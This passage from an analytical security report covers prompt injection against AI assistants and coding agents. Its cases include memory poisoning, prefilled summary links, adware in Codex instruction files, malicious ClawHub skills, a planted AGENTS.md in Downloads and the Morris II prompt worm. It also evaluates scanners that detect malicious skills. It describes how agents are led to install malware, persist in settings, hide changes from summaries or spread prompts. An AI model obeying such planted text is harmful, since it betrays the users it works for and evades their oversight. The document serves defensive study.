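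A long-time user's memory store also contains many genuine memories. *MemoryDojo* (2026) filled several memory systems with ordinary conversation history before the attack. Poisoning still worked, but the effect was weaker because the planted memory competed with the others for retrieval. In three of the systems, poisoning also made the assistant worse at recalling genuine history, which the user might mistake for ordinary forgetfulness.

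*MEMORY Wins All* (2026) emphasises how long the effect can last. The assistant treats its memory as trusted context, so a planted entry can affect every request that recalls it until someone deletes it. The paper lists several ways to plant an entry, including through content that the agent reads and conversations with other agents.

A planted preference can cause harm without naming a product. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) describes how one line in a document, email or tool result can get an assistant to save a preference for short answers, which may lead it to leave out a warning the user needed. When asked to help with choices that depended on the user's values, two models picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 80 to 95% of answers after the preference was planted, compared with none when the memory was neutral. Such an answer may contain no false statements, so a fact-checker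 would find no error.

A poisoned memory is also hard to clean up, because a planted preference can look like a real change of mind. *CAPTURE* (2026) tries to tell the two apart. For untrusted sources, a simple check on where a memory came from did better than CAPTURE's own method, but not when the user and the attacker wrote the same kind of sentence. Such a check could flag a note saved from Alder's brochure, but not one that came from the user's own message.

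### Links that write the user's prompt

Some companies insert their own instructions into a user's message to an AI assistant. In February 2026, Microsoft described "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains instructions to summarize the page and to remember the company, for instance as a trusted source for future conversations.

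Unlike injection by retrieval, which brings in a stranger's text as tool output, this method delivers the text as the user's own prompt, because the link's address contains it and the assistant's website loads it into the message box. A model trained to trust the user over web pages will treat the request to remember something as the user's wish. The user can see the full address by hovering over the button, but few people have a reason to read it.

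Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All 31 companies were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and one sold security products. Most of the published examples only instruct the assistant to remember a site as a good source. The most aggressive ones include whole paragraphs of marketing copy for the assistant to save.

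The study counted attempts but did not measure whether they changed recommendations. Each distinct prompt might have appeared in one email or in thousands, and Microsoft did not report how many people clicked or how often an assistant saved the request. Microsoft's story of a finance chief who signs a large contract after such a click is fictional. The company notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in its own Copilot.

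Microsoft calls the technique widespread, which is hard to judge from 31 companies without knowing how many links it examined. But the number could easily grow. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools, including a code package called CiteMET, whose promoters call them a growth hack for getting into AI memory. A marketing department can add the button without knowing anything about prompt injection, and may not think of it as an attack.

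An honest company could offer the same summary button without the request to remember. Most assistants let users view and delete saved memories, so someone who has clicked one of these links can check for an entry they didn't ask for.

### Advertising through an agent's standing instructions

Coding agents also read files of standing instructions at the start of each session. In *Prompt Adware* (2026), the security company Check Point named a new way to exploit these files. A package called Haiou was meant to jailbreak OpenAI's Codex, but it also added an advertisement to Codex's global instructions. An ordinary greeting could then make the agent promote a website.

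The website sold access to a gateway, a service that passes requests from an application to a model provider. Codex isn't officially available in mainland China, so Haiou's users may well have been looking for such a service. Check Point suggests that the free jailbreak was meant to attract paying customers (The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Prompt Adware Hidden in OpenAI Codex Jailbreak Toolkit* (2026)).

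Haiou appeared on GitHub on July 10, 2026. By early November, 403 people had starred it and 77 had copied its repository. These numbers don't show how many people installed it. The package had also spread inside Codex-X, a tool for configuring Codex.

Prompt adware lasts from one session to the next, as a poisoned memory does, but it starts with more trust. The agent treats the file as its owner's instructions, and the user chose to install the package that changed it. Haiou needed no conventional program to display the advert.

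The known harm is small. Drimel (2026) reports in *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* that Check Point saw no theft of company data and had no evidence that the gateway was malicious. Haiou's developer also seems to have experimented with Claude Code, but in Check Point's tests Claude Code recognised the injection and refused to follow it.

Drimel's larger concern is that someone could use the same method to slant technical advice. A line that made the agent slightly prefer one company's database would be much harder to notice than an advert in reply to "hello", but Check Point has not reported finding one.

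### Whether people notice

Most of the experiments above used models as both the assistants and the judges. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested people instead. In two experiments, 2,012 frequent ebook readers chose a book to receive from a catalogue of Kindle titles. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

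Because the chatbot's bias came from the operator's instructions rather than injected text, the experiment shows how people respond to a biased assistant, but not how easily an outsider could create one.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
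| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Instructing the chatbot to persuade participants raised the rate at which they chose sponsored books by 34 percentage points compared with the neutral chatbot. The increase was 14 points when the chatbot also concealed its purpose. Only 22% of participants noticed any bias when the chatbot persuaded openly, and 15% when it concealed its purpose. Those who did notice could usually name a promoted book, so the main difficulty was suspecting bias in the first place.

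The warning and labels roughly doubled detection, but the drop in sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. People may accept a recommendation they know is an advert if the argument for it appeals to them. This is a problem for any defence that only labels suspicious answers.

Participants could swap their book for a dollar. About a third kept the book, with no significant difference between the conditions. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion conditions. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the others. A poor choice also had little consequence. People might be more careful with a medical question or a large contract, but this experiment didn't test that.

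The study also didn't test whether people check an answer against other sources. Microsoft advises users who doubt a recommendation to ask the assistant for its reasons and references. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this has limits. They had models rate the credibility of their own answers about consumer technology from 0 to 1. After successful attacks, the models rated their answers 0.61 on average, while a separate model given only the question and the answer rated them 0.30. A second assistant that hasn't been given the planted pages may therefore be a better check than the one that wrote the answer.

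## How injection delivers and spreads malware

A buyer who trusts an assistant enough to choose the wrong supplier may also install malware if the assistant recommends it. An agent that can run commands may install the malware without the buyer's involvement. Sometimes no program is involved, and following the written instructions is enough to cause harm.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Where someone can stop it |
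|---|---|---|
| A model recommends a harmful link or package to a person | Text in something the assistant reads | The host can remove the malware, the browser or operating system can warn about it, and the person can decline to run it |
| An agent installs or runs the malware | Text that reaches an agent with permission to run commands | The marketplace can remove the malware, and the agent's software can ask for approval or run commands in a sandbox |
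| The written instructions are the malware | An agent that can save text it will read again, or send text to other agents | The agent's software can protect its memory and settings files, the user can inspect them, and a person can approve outgoing messages |

Real attacks often combine these routes.

### Malware that a person installs

Bing Chat offered a fake browser update in 2023, and GPT-5.4-mini recommended an invented OpenClaw skill, but both happened only in laboratory tests. An attacker could publish real malware under the name of an invented skill.

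Real attackers have used a skill's documentation to trick people into running malicious commands. According to SC Media's *Massive OpenClaw supply chain attack floods OpenClaw with malicious skills*, they used ClickFix, in which a person copies and runs a command, believing it is a repair or setup step. Operating systems ask for approval before running a program downloaded from the internet, but that check offers less protection when the user enters the command.

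Documentation that contains a malicious setup command can fool a person who reads it directly. A model adds to the risk when it restates the setup step in its own words, because the user then sees advice from an assistant they trust instead of a stranger's page.

### How a skill joins instructions to scripts

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, describe how an agent uses a skill:

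1. At the start of a session, the agent's software reads the skill's name and description.
2. When a request matches the description, the software adds the full instructions to the context window.
3. The agent follows the instructions and runs any script they call for.

Suppose the buyer installs a skill that compares paper prices. Its instructions have the agent run a script that reads a price list. The script runs under the buyer's account, and the skill format doesn't limit it to price lists, so it can also open the buyer's other files. Unit 42 adds that a malicious skill can act through any service the agent is already logged in to, without exploiting a software flaw.

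Software packages have carried malware for years, but they usually run their code when someone installs or loads them, while a skill runs its code in the middle of a task. Guo and colleagues point out that this makes harmful steps look like progress. For example, reading a password file can look like setting up a login.

The harmful part of an attack can be in the script, in the instructions, or split between them. In a split attack, the instructions get the agent to prepare a file that a script then uses, and neither the instructions nor the script has to look malicious on its own.

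To find out which of these attacks work, Guo and colleagues used a model with its safety training removed to write 3,757 malicious skills. They ran each skill in a sandbox with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The intended behaviour occurred for 94.5% of the skills with harmful code, 91.9% of the divided ones and 75.8% of those that relied on instructions alone. The model could rewrite a failed skill up to three times, so these figures are not attack success rates. For skills that relied on instructions, the researchers also counted cases where the agent noticed the attack and refused. The 75.8% therefore overstates how often such an attack would succeed, even against this one agent.

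### What the malicious skills on ClawHub did

ClawHub is the marketplace for OpenClaw, an assistant that people run on their own computers. It opened in January 2026, and attackers arrived within weeks. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports that the marketplace grew from fewer than 2,000 skills at its opening to nearly 50,000 in April.

In early February, the security company Koi Security audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 335 of these used a fake prerequisite. Each skill appeared to do something useful, such as tracking a cryptocurrency wallet or summarising videos, but its documentation listed another program to install first. That program was Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords and other data from Macs. Koi Security named the campaign ClawHavoc.

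Guo and colleagues later collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, and two security researchers checked each one by hand. Their June 2026 paper classifies the skills by what they do:

| Behaviour | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering malware | 609 | 86.6% |
| Stealing passwords or access keys | 33 | 4.7% |
| Sending out files or data | 18 | 2.6% |
| Gaining higher privileges on the computer | 15 | 2.1% |
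| Changing the agent's goals, identity or rules | 12 | 1.7% |
| Downloading and running other code | 7 | 1.0% |
| Other | 9 | 1.3% |

Almost all of the malicious skills are conventional malware in a new format. A fake prerequisite appears in 607 of them, and 247 target cryptocurrency. Only the 12 that attack the agent itself have no equivalent among older malicious packages.

Two accounts uploaded 569 of the 703 skills, or 81%. The search method probably adds to this concentration, because the researchers started from publicly reported cases and then looked for other skills by the same authors. This favours large campaigns over lone attackers nobody has reported. The sample is therefore good evidence of what the known campaigns did, but weaker evidence of what else is on the marketplace.

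When documentation lists a fake prerequisite, the attack is an ordinary scam if a person reads it and installs the program, but prompt injection if an agent does so for the user. The published counts don't show how often each happened.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the campaign was prompt injection. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, examined 76 malicious skills for the security company Snyk. They found harmful code in all of them and prompt injection in 91%. Guo and colleagues call prompt injection nearly absent from their 703 skills.

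Different definitions explain much of this gap. Snyk counts any hidden or deceptive instruction outside the skill's stated purpose as prompt injection, and one skill can fall into several of its categories. Guo and colleagues give each skill a single main label and mostly treat a fake prerequisite as a code attack. Yet their introductory example of prompt injection is a skill whose fake prerequisite gets an agent to download and run a program. Snyk's broader definition better fits what happens when an agent reads the skill.

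### Why the counts of malicious skills differ

Antiy's *ClawHavoc*, from a Chinese security company, gives the largest of the well-known totals, at 1,184. Snyk's 76 is the smallest.

| Source | What it counted | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, in The Hacker News | Malicious skills in an audit of 2,857, early February 2026 | 341 |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Skills confirmed by hand among the 3,984 ever hosted by February 3 | 76 |
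| Antiy | All malicious skills that had ever appeared, including removed ones | At least 1,184 |
| Guo and colleagues | Skills whose files the researchers could recover and confirm, by June | 703 |

Snyk's count of 76 malicious skills is a minimum because its staff ran out of time to review every skill its scanner flagged. The scanner found at least one critical problem in 534 skills, but some of those may not be malicious.

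The totals also depend on whether an audit includes deleted skills. ClawHub deleted many malicious skills, so a later audit of the live marketplace would miss them. Antiy included deleted skills. Guo and colleagues recovered some from repository histories, but could not count skills whose files were gone.

The effect of duplicates on the counts is less clear. Snyk counted all versions of a skill as one but counted copies republished under a new name or account separately. Antiy attributes 677 malicious packages to a single account, more than the combined total from the two largest accounts in the 703-skill collection. Either some of that account's uploads could not be recovered, or the two teams counted copies differently.

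Sources also disagree on what the campaign's name covers. Koi Security used "ClawHavoc" for the 335 skills that spread Atomic Stealer, whereas Tencent applies it to all 1,184 and dates their release to late January. That date is hard to reconcile with Koi Security's count of 341 in early February. Antiy says only that the skills had appeared at some point, which is easier to believe. Other reports give totals above 800, as expected from counts made while the uploads continued.

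The share of malicious skills varies just as much, from about 2% in Snyk's confirmed cases to 12% in Koi Security's audit and 17% in a Bitdefender estimate from the marketplace's first weeks, cited by Unit 42. None of these figures measures infections. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw many malicious skills with high download counts, but an attacker can inflate those counts.

ClawHub could have stopped much of the campaign before anyone downloaded a skill. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that marketplaces hold back every skill with a critical warning until a person has reviewed it. When they published, 8 of the 76 skills they had confirmed as malicious were still available. They also found one attacker who used a program to create more than 40 skills on the same pattern, so removing skills one at a time is slow.

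### The planted file in a Downloads folder

An injected instruction can also lead an agent to malware that is already on the internet. In October 2026, the company Forever Security reported that it had blocked a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing `function-color`, a known malicious package on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. The agent was following a file named AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder, according to the company's *Markdown Is the New Executable*.

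AGENTS.md is a file of standing instructions for a project, and Codex reads any such file in the folder where it starts. This one looked like ordinary engineering notes, with an instruction near the end to install the package.

Forever Security stopped the agent before any code ran, so this real attempt did not cause an infection. Nobody knows how the file got there. The company suspects a website, because a web page can start a download without a click and choose the file's name and contents. Marc David (2026) reports in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that when the news site BleepingComputer tried a demonstration page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking, though they showed a notification, and Brave asked first. A website could have planted the file, but someone could also have downloaded it with other material and not noticed.

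Forever Security then ran the original file in an isolated virtual machine. Codex added an entry to its own settings, and that entry started the installation. Because the settings apply to the whole computer, the entry would load again in later sessions, whatever folder the user opened. The attack worked in more than 90% of attempts, but most attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the company ran the real package only once.

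It is unclear how much damage the package would have done to the customer. According to David, the campaign behind the package delivers malware to Windows computers, but the planted file used a macOS tool to start the installation.

The company also tested Claude Code, using a different file that tried to redirect the agent's traffic to a server the company controlled. This exposed a login token in about half of the tests. The company found Claude harder to fool than Codex, but the two files had different aims, so their success rates are a poor measure of the difference.

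OpenAI and Anthropic could make their agents ignore instruction files in Downloads, or ask before changing their own settings, and still have them follow the files in a developer's projects. Forever Security therefore goes too far in arguing that the companies have nothing to repair because agents are supposed to follow instruction files. Users can protect themselves now by starting agents only in folders whose contents they control.

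The company's estimate of how many people are exposed should also be treated with caution. The company reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder. Elsewhere in the same report, it describes that half as companies whose employees use such agents at all, which would be a much weaker finding.

### A malicious extension that needed no injection

On October 29, 2026, a week after Forever Security's report, an attacker spread malware to users by placing altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the extension marketplace of Cursor, which makes a coding assistant. The copies were available for about 11 hours. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* reports that at most 5,000 people may have received the malware.

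The attacker relied on exposed credentials and did not need a model to read or follow any instructions. Fireworks, an outside company that trained and ran models for Cursor, had exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it. The attacker used the key to open a store of records from coding agents' sessions, a few of which contained unredacted passwords and keys. With those, the attacker got into several of Cursor's internal tools, found another credential and used it to replace the extension. Anthropic's own systems were not involved.

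The extension contained ordinary malicious code. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the code collected details about the computer and tried to open a backdoor that would let the attacker log in. The backdoor failed on most machines because the code had errors and lacked administrator rights. The code still added the attacker's login key, sent the details out and installed scripts that kept running after the user removed the extension.

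A model that never followed injected instructions would have made no difference here. The useful protections were the usual ones, such as guarding credentials and checking that an extension comes from its publisher. AI played an indirect part, since agents' session records can preserve secrets that a user pasted months earlier.

### Instructions that stay on the computer

Malware that ends with the session does limited damage, so attackers look for a way to restart it. Conventional malware uses the operating system's list of startup programs, but an agent's files can serve the same purpose.

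One of the skills that Guo and colleagues collected, called project-init, adds a command to Claude Code's settings. Every later session downloads and runs the attacker's code, even if the user never opens the skill again. Deleting the skill would not stop this, because the command is in a different file.

Code editors have a similar weakness that involves no AI. Google Cloud describes a project settings file that makes Visual Studio Code download and run code when the user opens the folder. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, confirmed that the file was malicious, and Google linked it to an attacker it was already tracking. In 2026, a worm that spread through poisoned npm packages combined the two methods, using one file that ran when a developer opened the project in an editor and another that ran when a session with the agent began. Removing the package left both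 files in place.

Instructions that are harmless when an agent installs them can be replaced later with malicious ones. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, supplies a skill that checks the site every few hours for a newer version of its own instructions. If there is one, the agent replaces the old text with it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that this would let Moltbook's operator take control of agents across its entire base of 1.5 million users. They do not report that the operator has done so. Anyone who took over the site could do the same.

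About 2.9% of the skills on ClawHub depended on outside text or code in this way, compared with 21% of those Snyk confirmed as malicious. The practice is so a warning sign, though many honest developers use it for updates. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise these developers to put everything in the package and let the marketplace handle new versions.

In a laboratory demonstration by NVIDIA, a malicious code library writes an AGENTS.md file when it detects that Codex is running it. The file contains instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the developer's programs and leave the change out of its summaries. The attacker already has code running on the machine through the library, and uses the injection to make Codex put the delay into the developer's own programs. The delay can then reach everyone who uses those programs.

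An assistant's memory can hold harmful instructions as well, as Pulipaka and colleagues showed in the laboratory.

Agents that check code for safety are also vulnerable to injection. Milanov and Khlaaf at the AI Now Institute asked AI agents to check an untrusted code library for security problems, a use that companies advertise. They showed that the library's author could get the agent to run malicious code during the check. A human reviewer can read a suspicious file without running it, but an agent with a command line may also run it. Running the check in a sandbox without access to the user's passwords would contain much of the damage.

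### Prompts that copy themselves

The email worm that Greshake and colleagues built in 2023 ran on a single mock assistant. In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi developed the idea in *Here Comes The AI Worm*. They called their worm Morris II, after the Morris worm that spread across the early internet in 1988.

To test a worm called Morris II, researchers built email assistants that searched past messages before drafting a reply. An incoming email contained a prompt that made the model repeat the prompt in its output, and the assistant stored the email. When a later search retrieved that email, the model copied the prompt into its reply, which carried it to the next mailbox. The worm could also send spam or steal private data. The experiment showed that such a worm could work, but it used a test environment and models that are now old, so it didn't show that one would spread among real users.

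Whether a worm spreads depends on how many new assistants each infected one infects. Suppose an infected assistant sends the prompt to $n$ people, a share $v$ of them use a compatible assistant, and each such assistant passes the prompt on with probability $c$. The average number of new infections is

$$R = n \times v \times c$$

The outbreak can grow if $R$ is above 1 and dies out if $R$ is below 1. With invented values of $n = 20$ and $v = 0.3$, the copying rates that Chang and colleagues measured, 18% for GPT-4o and 64% for GPT-4o-mini, would give $R \approx 1.1$ and $R \approx 3.8$. A model that copies the prompt 1% of the time would give $R = 0.06$, so one infected assistant would lead to about 0.06 further infections in total.

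Better models can therefore reduce the number of victims more than proportionally, because they can push a worm's spread below the level it needs to sustain itself. Requiring a person to approve each outgoing email can do the same, if the person notices the extra text. The calculation leaves out repeat opportunities to spread, since an email that stays in a mailbox can come up in many searches.

Chang and colleagues measured the copying step in a single mailbox and did not follow a worm from one user to the next. The closest case outside the laboratory is a pair of ClawHub skills, moltbookagent and publish-dist. Guo and colleagues found that these skills rewrite the agent's own instructions to serve something called Project Exodus, collect other agents' instructions and spread the project to those agents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that the skills also insert hidden characters into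 every message the agent writes, but saw no malicious action beyond the attempts to manipulate agents. Neither team reports that another agent adopted the instructions.

The npm worm spread among real developers, but it copied itself with ordinary code. It used the agent's settings only as another way to restart.

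## Why hidden malware is hard to detect

Most malware scanners are designed to find harmful code like that of the npm worm. A malicious skill can do similar damage with an instruction in plain English, and the same instruction may be legitimate in another skill. A scanner therefore has to check whether an instruction fits the skill's stated purpose.

### What conventional scanners look for

The simplest scanners compare a file with a list of known malware. They raise few false alarms but find only what someone has already reported. In tests by Guo and colleagues, VirusTotal, a Google service that checks a file with many antivirus programs, wrongly flagged 4 of 4,000 benign skills. It caught 87.9% of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, most of which led to known malicious downloads. It caught only 21.6% of the malicious skills in the full test set, which also includes thousands of generated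 skills covering many other kinds of attack.

Other scanners search code for suspicious patterns, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it immediately. Yang, Fu and colleagues point out in *SkillGate* (2026) that the usual scanners of this kind read source code but not Markdown, the text format in which developers write a skill's instructions. Searching Markdown as well solves only part of the problem. Suppose Alder Paper publishes a skill that compares paper prices, and its instructions tell the agent to email each comparison to Alder's sales desk. That instruction contains no suspicious command, and a rule against sending email would also flag every skill meant to email reports.

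An attacker can also split the harm between a skill's instructions and a script, so that neither looks bad alone. Guo and colleagues paired scanners for software packages with filters for prompt injection. When an alarm from either tool was enough to flag a skill, the pairs that caught nearly all the malicious skills also flagged most benign ones. When both tools had to agree, the pairs with few false alarms missed almost all the malicious skills. Each tool examines only one half of the skill, so no combination of their verdicts shows whether the script fits the instructions.

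Skills pose a further problem for prompt-injection filters, because the filters look for instructions in text that should contain only data, and a skill consists entirely of instructions. One filter, Attention Tracker, flagged all 4,000 benign skills.

A third kind of scanner runs the skill in a sandbox and records what it does. This can reveal code that isn't in the package because the skill downloads it later. But the scanner only records what happens during the test. A skill may run its malicious code only on a particular date or kind of computer, and the server it contacts may send something harmless during the test.

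### How Liu and colleagues narrowed 98,380 skills to 157

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, combined all these methods except the list of known malware. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two public directories, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which list skills that developers keep on GitHub. They then narrowed the collection in three steps:

1. Software searched every skill for 14 patterns, such as reading stored passwords or sending data to an outside address. GPT-5.2 also read the written instructions for attempts to override the user, hide directions or push the agent towards unsafe actions.
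2. The researchers ran each flagged skill in a sandbox containing fake passwords and keys. They tried three to five different requests per skill, with a time limit of 60 seconds, and recorded network traffic and file access.
3. Two researchers separately examined each skill that had done something suspicious, such as sending out a fake key. They counted it as malicious only if both found the evidence at least probable.

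| Stage | Skills remaining | Share later confirmed as malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Flagged by patterns or GPT-5.2 | 4,287 | 3.7% |
| Suspicious behaviour in the sandbox | 762 | 20.6% |
| Confirmed by both researchers | 157 | 100% |

Most of the 605 skills that the reviewers rejected in the last step were legitimate tools, such as password managers and security testing programs. These tools do many of the things malware does, but their users want them to.

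The directories removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. Liu and colleagues treat this as independent confirmation, but a directory loses little by deleting a skill that security researchers report. The two reviewers' agreement in 94.5% of cases is better evidence.

### Where the harmful parts were

The researchers counted 632 "vulnerabilities", or separate uses of an attack technique, in the 157 skills. Of these, 84.2% were in SKILL.md, the file of written instructions, and only 8.5% were in executable code. Most of the rest were in configuration files.

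Liu and colleagues found 84.2% of the vulnerabilities (532 of 632) in the instruction file, SKILL.md, but classed only 209 of the 632 as attacks on the instruction level. At least 323 of those in SKILL.md must therefore be something other than attempts to persuade the agent, such as a command for it to download and run a program. A pattern scanner could find many of these if it read that file.

The figures also depend heavily on one attacker, who published 85 of the 157 malicious skills. These 85 skills each imitated a different brand, using a template with 26 identical lines, and together they account for 370 of the 632 vulnerabilities. A scanner that recognised the template would have found more than half of the malicious skills but none of the others.

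Liu and colleagues also conclude that attackers fall into two types, data thieves and agent hijackers, because skills that download and run outside code rarely try to override the agent's instructions. Only 8 of the 157 skills did both. The large campaign accounts for most of this pattern. If all 85 of its skills belong to the data-thief type, as their shared template suggests, 8 of the remaining 72 do both, compared with about 11 expected by chance. That difference is too small to establish two types. Their advice to look for both harmful code and harmful instructions is sound whether or not the two types exist.

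Users could not identify malicious skills by their names or file sizes. A skill called math-calculator gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer. Another skill was a copy of a legitimate one for making presentations, with three lines added to a file of nearly 500. The added lines had the agent run a "backup" that uploaded the user's files to the attacker. Someone comparing the two versions would notice the change at once, but a user who saw only the copy would have little reason to question a backup step.

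### Shadow features

Liu and colleagues define a "shadow feature" as something a skill does that a reader could not infer from its public description. Two researchers compared each skill's description with its behaviour and counted a feature only if both agreed. Of the 157 skills, 115 (73.2%) had at least one shadow feature.

| Kind of shadow feature | Share |
|---|---|
| Contact with an undocumented network address | 47.2% |
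| A step that runs only under certain conditions | 18.4% |
| Code written to be hard to read | 11.0% |
| Instructions in comments or hidden markup | 6.7% |
| Other, such as changing files silently | 16.7% |

Alder's price skill would have a shadow feature if its description didn't mention the email to the sales desk. If Alder disclosed the email, the buyer could decide whether to accept it.

The paper recommends comparing a skill's description with its behaviour as the most productive way to find malicious skills, on the grounds that honest developers have no reason to hide what their software does. But many honest developers write incomplete descriptions, so the comparison could also flag harmless skills. The researchers counted shadow features only in malicious skills, so their figures don't show how many false alarms to expect.

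*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that works out what a skill is for and then checks whether that purpose explains its suspicious steps. On a benchmark of 2,863 malicious and 1,643 benign skills, it caught 96.1% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 5.0% of the benign ones. Without the analysis of purpose, it caught only 29.2% of the malicious skills.

Checking a skill's behavior against its description can fail because the attacker also writes the description. In a later search of other marketplaces, researchers found a skill that was described as a secure backup for credentials and uploaded the user's private keys. Uploading keys fits that description, so only the destination shows that the skill is malicious. Ou and colleagues found that most of their detector's remaining errors on real malicious skills were missed attacks, some of which may have looked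 consistent with the skill's stated purpose.

### How many malicious skills the search missed

Liu and colleagues report that 99.6% of their detector's alarms were right (its precision) in a test on 150 malicious and 150 benign skills. The malicious skills came from the 157 they had already confirmed, and the benign ones came from skills in which the first step had found nothing. The test therefore left out the hardest cases, legitimate skills that look suspicious.

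To estimate recall, two researchers examined 413 of the 4,130 skills that the first step had flagged but the full process had not confirmed.

| Verdict on the sample | Share | Scaled to all 4,130 |
|---|---|---|
| Had triggers that did not fire within the 60-second limit | 93.2% | About 3,850 |
| Legitimate security tools | 4.9% | About 200 |
| Missed attacks that needed more than one session | 1.9% | About 78 |

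The estimate of 78 missed attacks is based on only eight skills in the sample, so the true number could be anywhere from about 40 to 155. If the search missed exactly 78 attacks among the flagged skills, it found 157 of 235, or about two thirds.

If every skill with a dormant trigger (the first row) is malicious, the search found less than 4% of the malicious skills among those it had flagged. The paper calls these skills "dormant malware" in one place and potential threats in another. Ordinary software also has many steps that run only under certain conditions, so a trigger that didn't fire is weak evidence of malice.

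The sample also fits poorly with the rest of the study. A fair sample of 413 would include about 60 of the 605 skills that the sandbox flagged and the reviewers then rejected. Since most of those were harmless, the sample should contain more than 30 harmless skills, but the researchers counted only about 20. They may have classed skills as dormant malware too readily.

The researchers did not sample the 94,093 skills that the first step left unflagged to see how many were malicious. The 150 benign test skills came from this group, but the researchers replaced 12 of their first choices after disagreeing about them. Even if all 150 had been clean, up to 2% of the group, or nearly 1,900 skills, could still be malicious. The study's count of 157 is therefore a firm minimum, and its data can't provide a useful maximum.

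### Why a good detector still raises mostly false alarms

Suppose a detector catches 95% of malicious skills and has a false positive rate of 1%, meaning it wrongly flags 1% of benign ones. If the 157 confirmed skills were the only malicious ones in the collection, the detector would catch 149 of them. It would also flag 982 of the other 98,223 skills, so only 13% of its roughly 1,130 alarms would be correct.

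With recall $r$, false positive rate $f$ and a share $\pi$ of skills that are malicious, the general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

When $\pi$ is very small, precision depends mainly on the false positive rate, $f$. This detector would need an $f$ of about 0.15% for half of its alarms to be correct. Raising its recall from 95% to 100% would add only eight correct alarms.

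The same detector's alarms would be right far more often in a marketplace under heavy attack. Koi Security audited ClawHub in February 2026 and found that 12% of the skills were malicious. At that rate, about 93% of the detector's alarms would have been right.

Researchers usually test detectors on collections with a far higher share of malware than a marketplace has. About half the skills in the benchmark by Guo and colleagues are malicious. The last column below applies their measured rates to a collection with 157 malicious skills among 98,380.

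| Scanner | Recall | Benign skills flagged, of 4,000 | Precision in the test | Precision with 157 in 98,380 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, rules plus a language model | 98.4% | 937 | 80.5% | 0.7% |
| Cisco, rules plus a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 | 71.4% | 0.4% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, language model | 86.6% | 620 | 84.6% | 0.9% |
| Cisco, rules only | 35.6% | 384 | 78.5% | 0.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan, rules | 28.7% | 82 | 93.2% | 2.2% |
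| VirusTotal, many antivirus programs | 21.6% | 4 | 99.5% | 26% |

The benign skills in this test were among the most downloaded on ClawHub. An average skill may do less and trigger fewer alerts, so the last column is a rough guide. Still, the scanner with the best recall would flag about 23,000 skills to find 154 malicious ones. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take one person about two years full-time.

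Some false alarms come from crude rules. Liu and colleagues found that Cisco's scanner flagged made-up passwords in test files and routine commands that clear temporary files. Skills that warn users about malware can also set off a detector, just as articles about prompt injection did in Google's search of the web. Developers can remove some of these alarms with better rules, but a password manager has to read passwords, so it may still trigger one.

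A marketplace can reduce the problem by checking skills in stages, as Liu and colleagues did. Each stage of their search raised the share of malicious skills among those left, from 0.16% to 3.7% and then to 20.6%, so people had to examine only 762 skills. But a malicious skill can escape detection at any stage.

### Comparing the methods

Four research teams have built detectors that show what each method can do: Yang and colleagues; Ou and colleagues; Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*; and Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloak and Detonate*.

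| Method | Test data | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Time or cost per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules alone (Yang and colleagues) | 150 malicious, 1,500 benign | 25.0% | 90.0% | 27.1% | About 0.1 seconds |
| Pattern rules, then a language model reads the flagged excerpts (Yang and colleagues) | The same | 87.5% | 76.9% | 1.1% | 0.8 seconds |
| Language-model scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, using a compact model (Ou and colleagues) | The 157 from Liu and colleagues, 299 benign | 73.3% | 87.3% | 16.7% | 94 seconds |
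| Compact model with evidence prepared by other software (Ou and colleagues) | The same | 89.2% | 73.7% | 4.8% | 19 seconds |
| Attention selects passages, then a language model judges them (Etteib and colleagues) | 21 malicious, 120 benign | 100% | 52.4% | 0% | About $0.00025 |
| Running the skill in a sandbox (Ji and colleagues) | 450 malicious, 150 benign | 99% | 96.7% | 2.0% | 153 seconds |

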